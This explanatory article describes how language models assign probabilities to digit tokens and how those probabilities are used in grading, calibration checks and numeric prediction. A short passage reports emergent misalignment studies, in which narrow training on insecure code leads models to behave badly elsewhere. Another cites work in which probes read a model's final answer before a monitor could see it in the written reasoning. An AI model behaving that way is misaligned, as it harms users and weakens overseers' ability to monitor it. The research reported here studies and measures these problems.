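# What the probabilities of output digits reveal about a language model, and the risks of exposing them

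## Digit tokens, their probabilities and who can see them

A large language model continues a prompt by computing a probability for every unit of text that could come next, picking one, appending it and repeating the process. It produces numbers the same way. When a model rates an essay 7 out of 9, it has also given some probability to 6, 8 and every other digit. Users normally see only the 7, but some companies that sell access to a model through an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send prompts and receive answers) also return some of the probabilities.

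Two answers that look identical can have very different probabilities. A model may give one 7 a probability of 98% and another only 40%, with 8 close behind at 35%. Researchers use these differences to get finer ratings from models and to study their uncertainty. The same probabilities can also reveal text hidden in a prompt, private numbers from the training data, or details of the model's design. Both the usefulness and the risk depend on how a digit gets its probability and on how much of the calculation an outsider can see.

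### From prompt to digit

Before the model runs, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, or runs of one or more digits. The model's input and output tokens all come from a fixed list, its vocabulary, which today often has more than 100,000 entries. The model converts the input tokens into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers. The output vector at the last position is the hidden state. Multiplying it by a large matrix gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

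Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. APIs commonly report the natural logarithm of this probability, the logprob:

$$\ln p_i = z_i - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A logprob of 0 means the token is certain, and lower values mean it is less likely. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for developers who use Google's models, gives a sample output in which the chosen word has a logprob of −0.0214, which is a probability of $e^{-0.0214}$, or 97.9%.

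Suppose now that a model is about to write a rating and that only three digits have logits high enough to matter.

| Digit | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.665 | −0.408 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.245 | −1.408 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.090 | −2.408 |

The exponentials add up to 82.07, and dividing each one by that total gives the token's probability. The logprobs of 7 and 8 differ by exactly 1, as their logits do. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the last two columns unchanged, so the logprobs determine the logits only up to a shared constant.

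The decoding method then chooses one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here 7. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so about one answer in four would be an 8. Either way, most of the information in the table is missing from the written digit. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' reasoning, similarly notes that a sampled yes-or-no verdict keeps only one bit of the distribution it was drawn from.

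A real model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't digits, such as a space or the word "seven". *Auditing the Judge* excludes such extra tokens from yes/no answers by dividing the probability of the "yes" tokens by the combined probability of the "yes" and "no" tokens. Similarly, dividing each digit's probability by the total for all ten digits gives the digit distribution, which sums to 1.

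### What temperature changes

The temperature $T$ divides every logit before the softmax. At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T = 0.5$ the probability of the 7 in the example rises to 0.867 and that of the 6 falls to 0.016. At $T = 2$ the three probabilities flatten to 0.507, 0.307 and 0.186. The ranking of the digits by probability never changes, and as $T$ approaches 0 sampling turns into greedy decoding.

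For a single digit, temperature affects sampling but does not change the hidden state or the logits. In a longer answer, temperature also affects which words come before the digit, and those words change the digit's logits. Anyone reading probabilities from an API also needs to know whether the provider computed them before or after applying the temperature. If they were computed after, multiplying the difference between two logprobs by $T$ restores the original difference.

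### One digit to a token, or three

So far each digit has been assumed to have its own token, but in many models it does not. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes how early tokenizers learned number tokens from their frequency in the training text, so that 710 might have a token while 711 had none. It also describes later tokenizers, which follow rules that differ between developers.

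| Rule | Examples | How 1234567 splits |
|---|---|---|
| One digit per token | Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen3 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 |
| Groups of three from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 123 456 7 |
| Groups of three from the right | Arcee Trinity Large | 1 234 567 |
| Learned from frequency | GPT-3, Claude 2.1 | Irregular |

The entry for Trinity comes from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Trinity's tokenizer groups digits from the right, so each token always stands for the same place value. Models in the same family can follow different rules. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) point out in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* that Llama 2 used a separate token for each digit, while newer Llama versions have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. For closed models, the rule may have to be inferred. *Watermark Claims Under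 Test* (2026) counted tokens for increasingly long numbers on two Claude models in September 2026 and found that the count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and so on. This is consistent with groups of three from the left, although token counts can't show where the boundaries are.

The choice decides what "the probability of a 7" means. With one digit per token, the probability of 73 is a product:

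$$P(73) = P(7)\,P(3 \mid 7)\,P(\text{end} \mid 73)$$

The first factor covers every answer that begins with 7, including 7 itself, all of the seventies and 700. With tokens of up to three digits, "7" and "73" are alternatives at the same position. The probability of a number in the seventies is then the sum of the probabilities of the ten tokens from "70" to "79".

*LLM-as-Jev* (2026), on using language models to choose among numbered options, notes that on a scale from 1 to 10, the ratings 1 and 10 share their first token if each digit is a separate token. If that token has probability 0.30 and a 0 follows it nine times in ten, the model gives 10 a probability of 0.27 and 1 a probability of 0.03. Someone who looks only at the first position could mistakenly assign the whole 0.30 to the lowest rating, when most of it belongs to the highest. A scale from 0 to 9 avoids this problem because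 every rating is a single digit.

Some tokenizers put a separate space token before a number. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that the number 9 takes two tokens in Mistral and Phi for this reason, but only one in Qwen and Gemma. With such a tokenizer, the first token of an answer may be a space with probability near 1, and the answer digit comes one token later.

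Grouping also changes what the model has to compute before it writes anything. To answer 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens must compute all of 578 at once, while a model with one-digit tokens needs only the 5 and can leave the rest for later steps, as *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains. Llama 3 8B has one token for each number up to 999, but Levy and Geva (2024) found in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that when it added several numbers, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit, often the tens or hundreds. For a sum of 833, an answer like 633 or 823 was more likely than 834, whereas a model that treated the sum as a single quantity would be expected to make errors close to the correct value.

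Levy and Geva then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. The probes recovered all the digits of a number about 90% of the time, both in Llama 3 and in Mistral 7B, which tokenizes each digit separately. Probes for the number as a whole succeeded less than 1% of the time. A model's second most likely number may therefore be far from its most likely one, which matters when averaging numbers by their probabilities to get an expected rating.

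### Digits that come after reasoning

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The softmax still gives a probability for the answer digit, but one that takes the reasoning as given. Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for the reasoning and $d$ for the digit. The API reports $P(d \mid x, r)$ for the one $r$ that the model happened to write. The chance that the model answers $d$ at all is an average over everything it could have written:

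$$P(d \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(d \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 7 in 70% of runs and to 4 in the other 30%, and the model then outputs that digit with probability 0.99. Each run looks nearly certain, even though the model answers 7 only about 70% of the time.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured this gap in GPT-3.5, an older model. They had the model write new endings from each token of a finished answer. In one case the final answer had a probability of about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last. In a physics problem, the outcome stayed uncertain for most of the answer and was settled only when the model first wrote its result, an acceleration. For the first digit of that result, 9 had a probability of 54% and 8 had 29%. The model wrote 9.8, but the correct option was 8.9. The probabilities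 at that first digit were the useful ones to read, because the outcome was no longer uncertain after it.

More recent work shows that the lost uncertainty is often useful. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. One model measured a 2-inch object as 3 inches, and its confidence in the 3 rose sharply as its reasoning converged on that answer. Across a set of mathematical questions, confidence rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers, so the increase did not help distinguish them.

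To find out why the answer's probability became less informative after reasoning, Welch and colleagues blanked out every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recomputed the probability. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Blanking out the answer raised the score to 0.475, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. At least on this task, most of the drop came from the answer already appearing in the reasoning.

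Those answers were mostly words, but Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found the same narrowing in digits in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, where models scored texts from 1 to 9. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's digit distribution averaged about 0.8 points when it scored immediately and 0.3 when it wrote a short explanation first.

The obvious remedy is to run the model many times and count the answers. In the experiments of Welch and colleagues, agreement among ten runs was a much better guide on mathematical questions when the model reasoned, with its score rising from 0.345 to 0.684. On a test of recognising pet breeds, where reasoning did not improve accuracy, agreement became a worse guide. Counting also takes many runs to become precise. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, confirmed on two small models that the error shrinks with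 the square root of the number of runs, as for any random sample. For an answer that turns up 70% of the time, the standard error is about ten percentage points after 20 runs and about three after 200.

Making the model answer before it reasons takes less compute. This works when the reasoning seldom changes the answer, which is sometimes the case. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found that a model built to forecast news events had largely settled on its answer and its confidence before the first word of reasoning. GPT-3.5's answer to the physics problem, by contrast, depended on its reasoning. Testing a sample of questions first can show which case a new task resembles.

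### Four levels of access

Work on AI auditing usually distinguishes three kinds of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as choosing inputs and seeing outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access as full use of its weights, the numbers set during training. For digit probabilities, it helps to divide grey-box access into seeing a short list of likely tokens and seeing a complete set of logits, because each can be used to answer different questions.

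| Access | What an outsider gets | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The digits the model writes | How often does each answer come up over many runs? |
| Top-k logprobs | Logprobs of the k likeliest tokens at each position | How close was the runner-up in this run? |
| All logits | A score for every token in the vocabulary | How likely was any given token, however improbable? |
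| Model weights | Every step of the calculation, and the means to alter it | Which internal activity led to this digit? |

Each level includes what the levels above it offer. An outsider who sees only text can still estimate a digit's probability by sending the same prompt $m$ times and dividing the number of times the digit appears by $m$. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) sets out this method for models without logprobs. The estimate is less reliable for rare digits. A digit with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 draws, which would make its estimated probability zero.

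Top-k logprobs remove that guesswork for the listed tokens and limit how likely the others can be. Dong's sample output lists three words with probabilities of 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%, so all other tokens share the remaining 0.9%, and none of them can have a probability above 0.4%. The Gemini interface in Dong's guide returns at most 20 alternatives. All ten single digits can fit in that list if other tokens do not crowd them out, but a scale from 0 to 100 has 101 candidates in a model with three-digit tokens. Short lists also make it hard to compare two models because, as *Diff Mining* (2026) warns, their top five tokens may barely overlap.

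Access to all logits closes these gaps. An outsider can add up the probabilities of the numbers from 70 to 79, recompute the probabilities at any temperature, or track a digit whose probability is one in a million. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists as an advantage of logits and logprobs that evaluators can estimate distributions directly instead of by sampling. This holds when the model writes the digit straight away. If it reasons first, even a complete set of logits describes only a single run, so the evaluator has to repeat the question to estimate the distribution across runs.

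Someone with the weights can examine the activations that lead to the logits. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two large reasoning models and could read the final answer from the activations well before a monitor could tell it from the written reasoning, especially on easy questions. Someone with the weights can also change the activations and see how the output changes, which is impossible with output probabilities alone. Levy and Geva altered the activations of Llama 3 to shift one digit of a number by five, then let the model continue. It wrote exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement, and came close about half the time.

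## Turning digit probabilities into a number

Suppose a model rates an essay from 0 to 9, and each digit is a single token. Four steps turn its probabilities into a rating:

1. Find the answer digit, which is the first token of the answer unless a space or other formatting comes before it.
2. Keep the probabilities of the ten digits and drop those of all other tokens.
3. Divide each digit's probability by the total for all ten, which gives the digit distribution.
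4. Multiply each digit by its rescaled probability and add up the results.

The outcome is the expected rating. With $p_d$ for the original probability of digit $d$, it is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,p_d}{\sum_{d=0}^{9} p_d}$$

If 7 has a probability of 0.54, 8 has 0.27 and 6 has 0.09, their sum is 0.90. Dividing each by 0.90 gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expected rating is 7.2. Without the division it would be 6.48, which is lower only because the model assigned the other 10% of the probability to words and spaces.

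The first step can go wrong when the model writes something before the score. Wang and colleagues looked for the score where the prompt's answer format placed it. When the prompt set no format, they used the last position where the possible scores together held more than half of the probability. If there was no such position, they recorded the lowest score, so a formatting failure counted as a bad review. When small models scored without explaining first, Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by starting the answer for them with words such as "Rating A:", which made the score the next token.

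### G-Eval and current practice

The use of expected ratings in model-based grading goes back to *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023). The method gives a model a criterion such as coherence, has it write out evaluation steps, and then asks it to fill in a form with a score. One digit, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, often dominated the written scores, and the models mostly wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied. Weighting each possible score by its probability and adding up the results gave finer scores.

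Liu and colleagues tested this on news summaries that people had already rated. They compared the model's scores with people's ratings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Weighting raised the average correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did not return probabilities at the time, so they sampled 20 scores per summary and used the frequency of each score as its probability. An average of 20 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.05, so these scores were coarser than ratings calculated from the exact probabilities.

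Wang and colleagues later ran a broader comparison, testing whether models gave the higher score to whichever of two responses people preferred. The average score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. When models scored each response separately, most of this advantage came from pairs whose most likely scores tied. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and the average was still right in about 72% of those. Replacing the 9-point scale with a 99-point one did not help the most likely score, which then tied in 20% of pairs.

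Researchers now routinely use expected ratings to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. A judge model typically scores each response from 0 to 100. In an example from *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the judge assigns a 60% probability to a rating of 30 and a 40% probability to a rating of 40, so the expected rating is 34.

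These studies also need a rule for judges that give little probability to numbers. The code in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) returns no score if the listed numbers hold less than 0.25 in total. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) refines this rule by letting the judge answer with either a number or "REFUSAL", for cases where the model under test declined to respond. It sets a response aside if the numbers and the refusal token together hold less than 0.25. Otherwise, it records a refusal if the refusal token has more probability than all the numbers combined, and an expected rating if not. A rating can therefore rest on as little as an eighth of the judge's probability. Rescaling hides how small that share was, so the results should also include the total before rescaling.

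### Why the spread matters

An expected rating can hide large differences between answers. In the first two rows of the table below, 7 is the most likely digit and has the same probability in both.

| Digit distribution | Likeliest digit | Expected rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 at 0.6, 8 at 0.4 | 7 | 7.4 | 0.49 |
| 7 at 0.6, 2 at 0.4 | 7 | 5.0 | 2.45 |
| 5 at 1.0 | 5 | 5.0 | 0 |

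The first model splits its probability between two similar ratings. The second splits its probability between a good rating and a bad one. Its expected rating is 5.0, but it gives the digit 5 no probability. The third model gives all its probability to 5. The last two models have the same expected rating, but their standard deviations of 2.45 and 0 show how much their distributions differ.

Even the standard deviation can fail to distinguish a model with no preference from one with two competing answers. A model that gives equal probability to every digit from 1 to 9 also has an expected rating of 5.0, and its standard deviation of 2.58 is close to that of the model split between 7 and 2. Reporting all ten probabilities avoids this ambiguity and takes little space.

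Spread can also enter the rating itself. Wang and colleagues tried a risk-averse version that subtracts a measure of how far the distribution extends below its average:

$$E - \sqrt{\sum_d p_d \,\max(E - d,\,0)^2}$$

Here $p_d$ is the rescaled probability. The formula lowers the first rating in the table from 7.4 to 7.1 and the second from 5.0 to 3.1. On one benchmark, it raised accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. These gains are small compared with those from using the average in the first place, which were 4 points for GPT-4o and 7 for Llama.

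Some models put almost all the probability on one digit. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), three models rated answers to questions about images from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its most likely rating a probability above 0.99 in 83% of cases, although it matched the human rating in only 32%. When one digit has that much probability, the expected rating differs from it by less than 0.04.

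The tiny probabilities of the other digits still contained information. Kumar and colleagues used a method trained on human ratings to predict a range for the human score from the logprobs of all five ratings. Among the three models, Gemini's logprobs produced the narrowest ranges. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it helps to know whether the second most likely rating is next to the most likely one or far from it. Probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million have clearly different logprobs, but the difference barely changes an average on a five-point scale.

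### Scales that break the calculation

The four steps assume that each rating is one token, which fails on a scale from 1 to 10 if the model writes one digit per token. In the earlier example, a first token "1" with a probability of 0.30 split into 0.27 for the rating 10 and 0.03 for the rating 1. If "7" has the remaining 0.70, the correct average is

$$7(0.70) + 10(0.27) + 1(0.03) = 7.63$$

Treating every "1" as a rating of one gives 5.2 instead. This mistake turns a favourable review into a middling one, and it lowers the scores of the best texts the most, because they are the most likely to get a 10.

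To correct the average, an evaluator has to know how likely "0" is after "1". Someone running the model can append "1" to the prompt and read the next probabilities. But if the model wrote "7", an API that returns probabilities only for the steps of the written answer won't show what could have followed "1". The evaluator then knows only that the average lies between 5.2, if every "1" means 1, and 7.9, if every "1" begins a 10. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when a model scored two texts in one answer, because the second score depends on the first. They noted that trying every possible first score is practical on a local model but multiplies the cost of using an API.

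Scales from 0 to 100 raise a similar problem. The judge used by Domingues and colleagues has to answer in a single token, which works only if the model has one token for every number up to 100. If each digit were a separate token, the judge would output only the 8 of 85. Domingues and colleagues count scores below 30 as misaligned, so such a judge would make every response look misaligned except those it refused to score.

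A 0-to-9 scale is the easiest to read correctly, but it may not produce the ratings closest to people's. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales on six benchmarks and found that overall agreement with people was highest on a 0-to-5 scale and lowest on a 0-to-10 scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to grade identical responses on thirteen scales. After conversion to a common 0-to-100 range, scores from the 0-to-10 scale were 4.1 points below the reference on one benchmark and 0.3 points above it on two others.

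No scale seems best for every model and dataset. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of model and dataset, and each scale was best at least once. It computed expected ratings much as above, by rescaling the probabilities of the allowed scores, and these usually agreed better with people's ratings than the most likely score did. Choosing the scale on one set of human ratings also gave better results on new texts than always using 1–5 or 1–10. A project with some human ratings can therefore test a few scales first, but changing scales partway through would make earlier and later scores hard to compare.

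### Digits missing from the list

APIs that return only top-k logprobs may leave out some of the digits. Suppose the visible digits hold 0.97 of the probability. If the missing 0.03 all belongs to digits, it adds nothing to the average when those digits are 0, and $9 \times 0.03 = 0.27$ when they are 9. The uncertainty is therefore at most 0.27 rating points. In general, if the visible digits hold $m$ in total, the true average satisfies

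$$\sum_{\text{visible}} d\,p_d \;\le\; E \;\le\; \sum_{\text{visible}} d\,p_d + 9(1-m)$$

The list often narrows this range, because no hidden token can be more likely than the last visible one. For example, an API might return five tokens: 7 at 0.60, 8 at 0.25, 6 at 0.09, 9 at 0.02 and 5 at 0.01. Rescaling these probabilities gives an average of 7.19, which is correct if the missing 0.03 belongs entirely to words and spaces. The hidden digits are 0 to 4, and each can have a probability of at most 0.01. In the worst case, 0, 1 and 2 have 0.01 each, and the average is 7.00. The true value lies between the two, so the uncertainty is 0.19 instead of 0.27.

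On a scale from 0 to 100, a missing probability of 0.03 can move the average by up to 3 points, which is enough to change the result for a response near a cut-off of 30. Reporting the lower and upper limits of the average shows when this could happen. Rescaling the probabilities of the visible numbers does not, because it treats the hidden numbers as if they had the same average.

### Numbers with several digits

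Prices, temperatures and laboratory results need more than one digit. *Numeracy for Language Models* (Spithourakis and Riedel, 2018) describes a model that writes numbers one character at a time, using the ten digits, a decimal point and a symbol for the end of the number. As with 73 earlier, the chain rule gives the probability of the complete number by multiplying the probability of each character, including the end symbol, given the characters before it.

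That last factor is easy to forget. Suppose a model begins a number with 1 with probability 0.5 and then writes a 2 with probability 0.4. The product, 0.20, is the combined probability of all numbers that begin with 12, including 12 itself, 12.7, 120 and 1,250. The number 12 has a probability of only 0.06 if the model ends the number there with probability 0.3. The number 120 has a probability of 0.09 if the model instead writes a 0 with probability 0.5 and then ends the number with probability 0.9. An observer who left out the end marker's probability would assign 0.20 to 12, even though 120 is more likely.

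For a continuous quantity, a string of digits stands for a range of values, or bin. For example, the digits "1.0" cover everything from 1.0 up to 1.1. If the model writes them with probability 0.06, dividing by the bin's width of 0.1 gives a probability density of 0.6 per unit. We can use densities to compare a model that writes one decimal place with one that writes three, because they correct for narrower bins holding less probability.

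The calculation treats values within a bin as equally likely, and it depends on using the correct bin edges. The bin for "12" runs from 12 to 13 if the model cuts off decimals, or from 11.5 to 12.5 if it rounds. Using the wrong edges shifts the whole distribution by half a unit.

Spithourakis and Riedel compared a model that writes numbers digit by digit with one that draws a smooth density from a mixture of bell curves and computes how much of it falls within each rounding bin. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would leave a model just as uncertain, and adjusted it for numbers missing from the model's vocabulary. On numbers in clinical records, perplexity was about 58,000 for an ordinary word-based model, 263 for the digit model and 226 for the smooth one. On scientific papers, the digit model did better than the smooth one, with 520 against 683. A smooth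 curve may suit measurements that vary gradually, but digits can also represent sharp peaks at favoured values.

Large language models later made such distributions available without training a special model. In *LLM Processes*, Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) gave six open models a list of known points on a curve, optionally with a description in words, and asked for the value at a new point. They put an end marker after every number in the prompt so that the model would end its own numbers the same way. To score a prediction, they multiplied the digit probabilities and converted the result to a density. They acknowledged that the probability of "12" plus an end marker need not equal the model's probability for the range from 12 to 13, but found that the resulting distribution closely matched the model's sampled numbers.

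On 10 of 12 artificial functions, Mixtral 8x7B gave the correct values a higher average log density than a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves with uncertainty. Its typical error was equal or lower on 8 of the 12. Predictions improved when the prompt listed the known points in order of distance from the new one. Negative numbers and wide ranges of values made predictions worse, probably because the model had to get more characters right.

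To predict several values, Requeima and colleagues either predicted each point separately or added each prediction to the prompt before making the next. The second method gave better results because it captured how the values depend on one another. However, it also made the joint probability of the values depend on the order of the points, which would not happen in a consistent statistical model.

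### Fixed-width numbers

Requeima and colleagues drew 50 samples for each point to find medians and ranges. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) computes them exactly. Its method adds leading zeros to give every number the same length, so 12 becomes 012 and 120 stays the same. This fixed length makes an end marker unnecessary. At each position, the method considers only the ten digit tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1.

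With equal lengths, comparing numbers digit by digit puts them in order of size. That makes the probability of exceeding a threshold easy to compute. Take two-digit numbers and a threshold of 73. A larger number either starts with 8 or 9, or starts with 7 and continues with a digit above 3:

$$P(Y > 73) = P(8) + P(9) + P(7)\,P(\text{next digit} > 3 \mid 7)$$

Digit probabilities give the probability that a two-digit number is above 73 without adding up the 26 numbers from 74 to 99. If the first digit is 8 or 9 with probability 0.10 and 7 with probability 0.60, and the digit after a 7 is above 3 half the time, the result is 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.40. For a range, the method follows the digits of both endpoints. Finding the probability of a three-digit number from 237 to 684 requires at most six digit distributions, although the range contains 448 numbers.

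The median can be found in a similar way. In the example, numbers below 70 have a combined probability of 0.30 and those in the seventies have 0.60, so the median starts with 7. By probability, it lies one third of the way through the seventies, since $(0.5 - 0.3)/0.6 = 0.33$, so its second digit is the first one at which the cumulative probability after a 7 reaches 0.33. The average takes more computation because it depends on the digits that could follow every possible beginning of the number. A three-digit number requires 111 digit distributions: one for the first digit, ten for the second and a hundred for the third. The median may also be the better summary when a model's likely errors are a single wrong digit, since an alternative such as 633 pulls the average far from 833 but may leave the median unchanged.

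Yan and colleagues developed the method mainly to train models on incomplete data. For example, a laboratory may report only that a value exceeds the highest concentration tested, and someone who stops a program after ten seconds learns only that it needed longer. People training models usually discard such records or replace each with a single number. Their method instead trains the model to raise the total probability of all values that fit the record.

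On artificial data where only 10% of the training values were exact, this cut the error in the predicted distributions by 56% compared with training on the exact values alone. On measurements of how strongly drug candidates block a heart protein, where about 30% of the training records gave only a limit, the model assigned higher probabilities to the test records overall. It did slightly worse on the test records with exact values, where its average negative log-probability was 6.86, compared with 6.79 when trained on exact values alone.

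The fixed format requires the user to choose the range and precision in advance. Yan and colleagues found that the computation stays fast as the number of digits grows, but did not test whether predictions stay accurate. Rescaling at every digit can also distort the probabilities of a model that wasn't trained on the format. If a model would normally stop after writing 7 in 95% of cases, forcing a second digit moves all of that probability to the seventies. Yan and colleagues avoid this by stating the format in the prompt and training the model on it.

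### How training shapes digit probabilities

The standard training loss, cross-entropy, does not depend on the distance between digits. If the correct digit is 7, the loss is $-\ln p_7$. Both distributions in the table above that give 7 a probability of 0.6 have a loss of 0.51, even though one puts the remaining probability on 8 and the other on 2. *DEL* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) compares several alternatives.

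Number Token Loss adds a penalty for the average distance from the correct digit $g$:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} p_d\,|d-g|$$

The penalty is 0.4 for the first distribution and 2.0 for the second. Training with it teaches a model that 8 is a smaller mistake than 2, but can also remove genuine uncertainty. If several people rate the same text differently, the penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on their median rating. Cross-entropy alone is lowest when the probabilities match how often people gave each rating.

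DIST²Loss instead trains the model towards a target that gives some probability to nearby digits. If the correct answer is 7 and the target probabilities fall by a factor of $e$ for each step away from it, 7 gets 0.48 and 6 and 8 get 0.18 each. If the correct answer is 9, all its neighbours are lower, so the target's expected rating is only 8.4. A model trained this way can spread probability over several digits even when the training data had no spread.

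Zheng and colleagues argue that the first loss makes digit distributions too sharp and the second makes them too flat. They also question whether numerical distance is the right guide, since digits in dates, addresses and serial numbers act as symbols. In addition, one model's internal representation of 0 was closer to that of 8 than to that of 1. Their own loss ignores distance and pushes probability towards the correct digit, less strongly as the wrong digits become unlikely. It improved accuracy on mathematical problems in four model families.

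A sharp distribution does little harm when a mathematical problem has one right answer. For ratings, the spread is part of the measurement, and a loss designed to make digits more certain could erase it. Cross-entropy is a strong choice when the aim is a good distribution. Yan and colleagues compared it with training directly on a score for how close a distribution lies to the true value. Cross-entropy did slightly better even on that score, with an average error of 0.2165 against 0.2197.

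## Checking whether digit probabilities express well-founded uncertainty

Suppose a wheel has ten equal sectors, seven marked 3 and three marked 8, so the chance that it stops on 3 is 70%. When a model is asked where the wheel will stop, it writes 3 with probability 0.98. When it is then asked how sure it is, it answers "90%".

The 0.98 is a token probability, which is how often the model would write 3 if asked the question repeatedly. The 90% is a stated confidence, which is itself text the model wrote. The 70% depends only on the wheel. A digit's probability can exactly describe what the model will write and still be a bad estimate of whether the answer is true.

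In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to roll a six-sided die. It answered 4 in all ten runs, with an average token probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt called the die fair. The correct probability is 0.17. In a separate chat about such prompts, GPT-4.1 described the right probabilities in words.

### Measuring calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right: of all the answers with a score of 0.8, 80% should be correct. Checking this takes a set of questions with known answers. The evaluator sorts the model's answers into groups by probability, compares each group's average probability with its share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error:

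$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{average probability}_b - \text{share correct}_b\,\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. The table shows made-up results for 200 questions with two possible answers each.

| Probability of the answer | Answers | Average probability | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
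| 0.7 to 0.9 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.18 |

The error is (40 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.15 + 100 × 0.18) / 200 = 0.145, so the probabilities are about 15 percentage points too high on average. Gaps measured on small groups are noisy. With 40 answers, the share correct has a standard error of about 8 points, so the gap of 0.05 could be due to chance. The gap of 0.18 in the group of 100 answers is more than four standard errors, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

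Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overconfident image judge described earlier, gave its ratings an average probability of at least 0.83 × 0.99 = 0.82, but only 32% of them matched the human ratings. By the same arithmetic, its calibration error was at least 0.82 − 0.32 = 0.50.

Scores can have low calibration error and still not help anyone choose which answers to double-check. If a model is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a probability of 0.70, it has no calibration error, but its right and wrong answers have the same score. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

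Poor calibration is often easier to repair than poor ranking. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.6 turns the three average probabilities in the table into about 0.54, 0.63 and 0.79, which cuts the error to about 0.01. With two possible answers, this rescaling leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. The evaluator has to choose the temperature on one set of questions and test it on another. A temperature that suits trivia questions may not suit medical ones.

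Training gives only a limited reason to expect calibration without such a repair. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the standard loss rewards calibrated predictions of the next token. A false statement that people often repeat can be a likely continuation, so even a model that predicts text perfectly can give it a high probability. Later training on preferred responses concentrates probability on fewer answers without making them correspondingly more accurate.

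### When the prompt fixes the right probabilities

For most questions, nobody knows what probability a model should give. Prompts about dice, wheels and marbles avoid this problem because they describe the probability of each outcome. Calibration here means that the model's token probabilities match the described ones, which differs from the term's usual meaning.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) built about 200,000 such prompts for *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*. In one, someone draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to complete the sentence with a colour. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when the correct probability was just over 50%. Other prompts described events such as lightning striking one of two kinds of tree, or asked for a number drawn evenly from a range.

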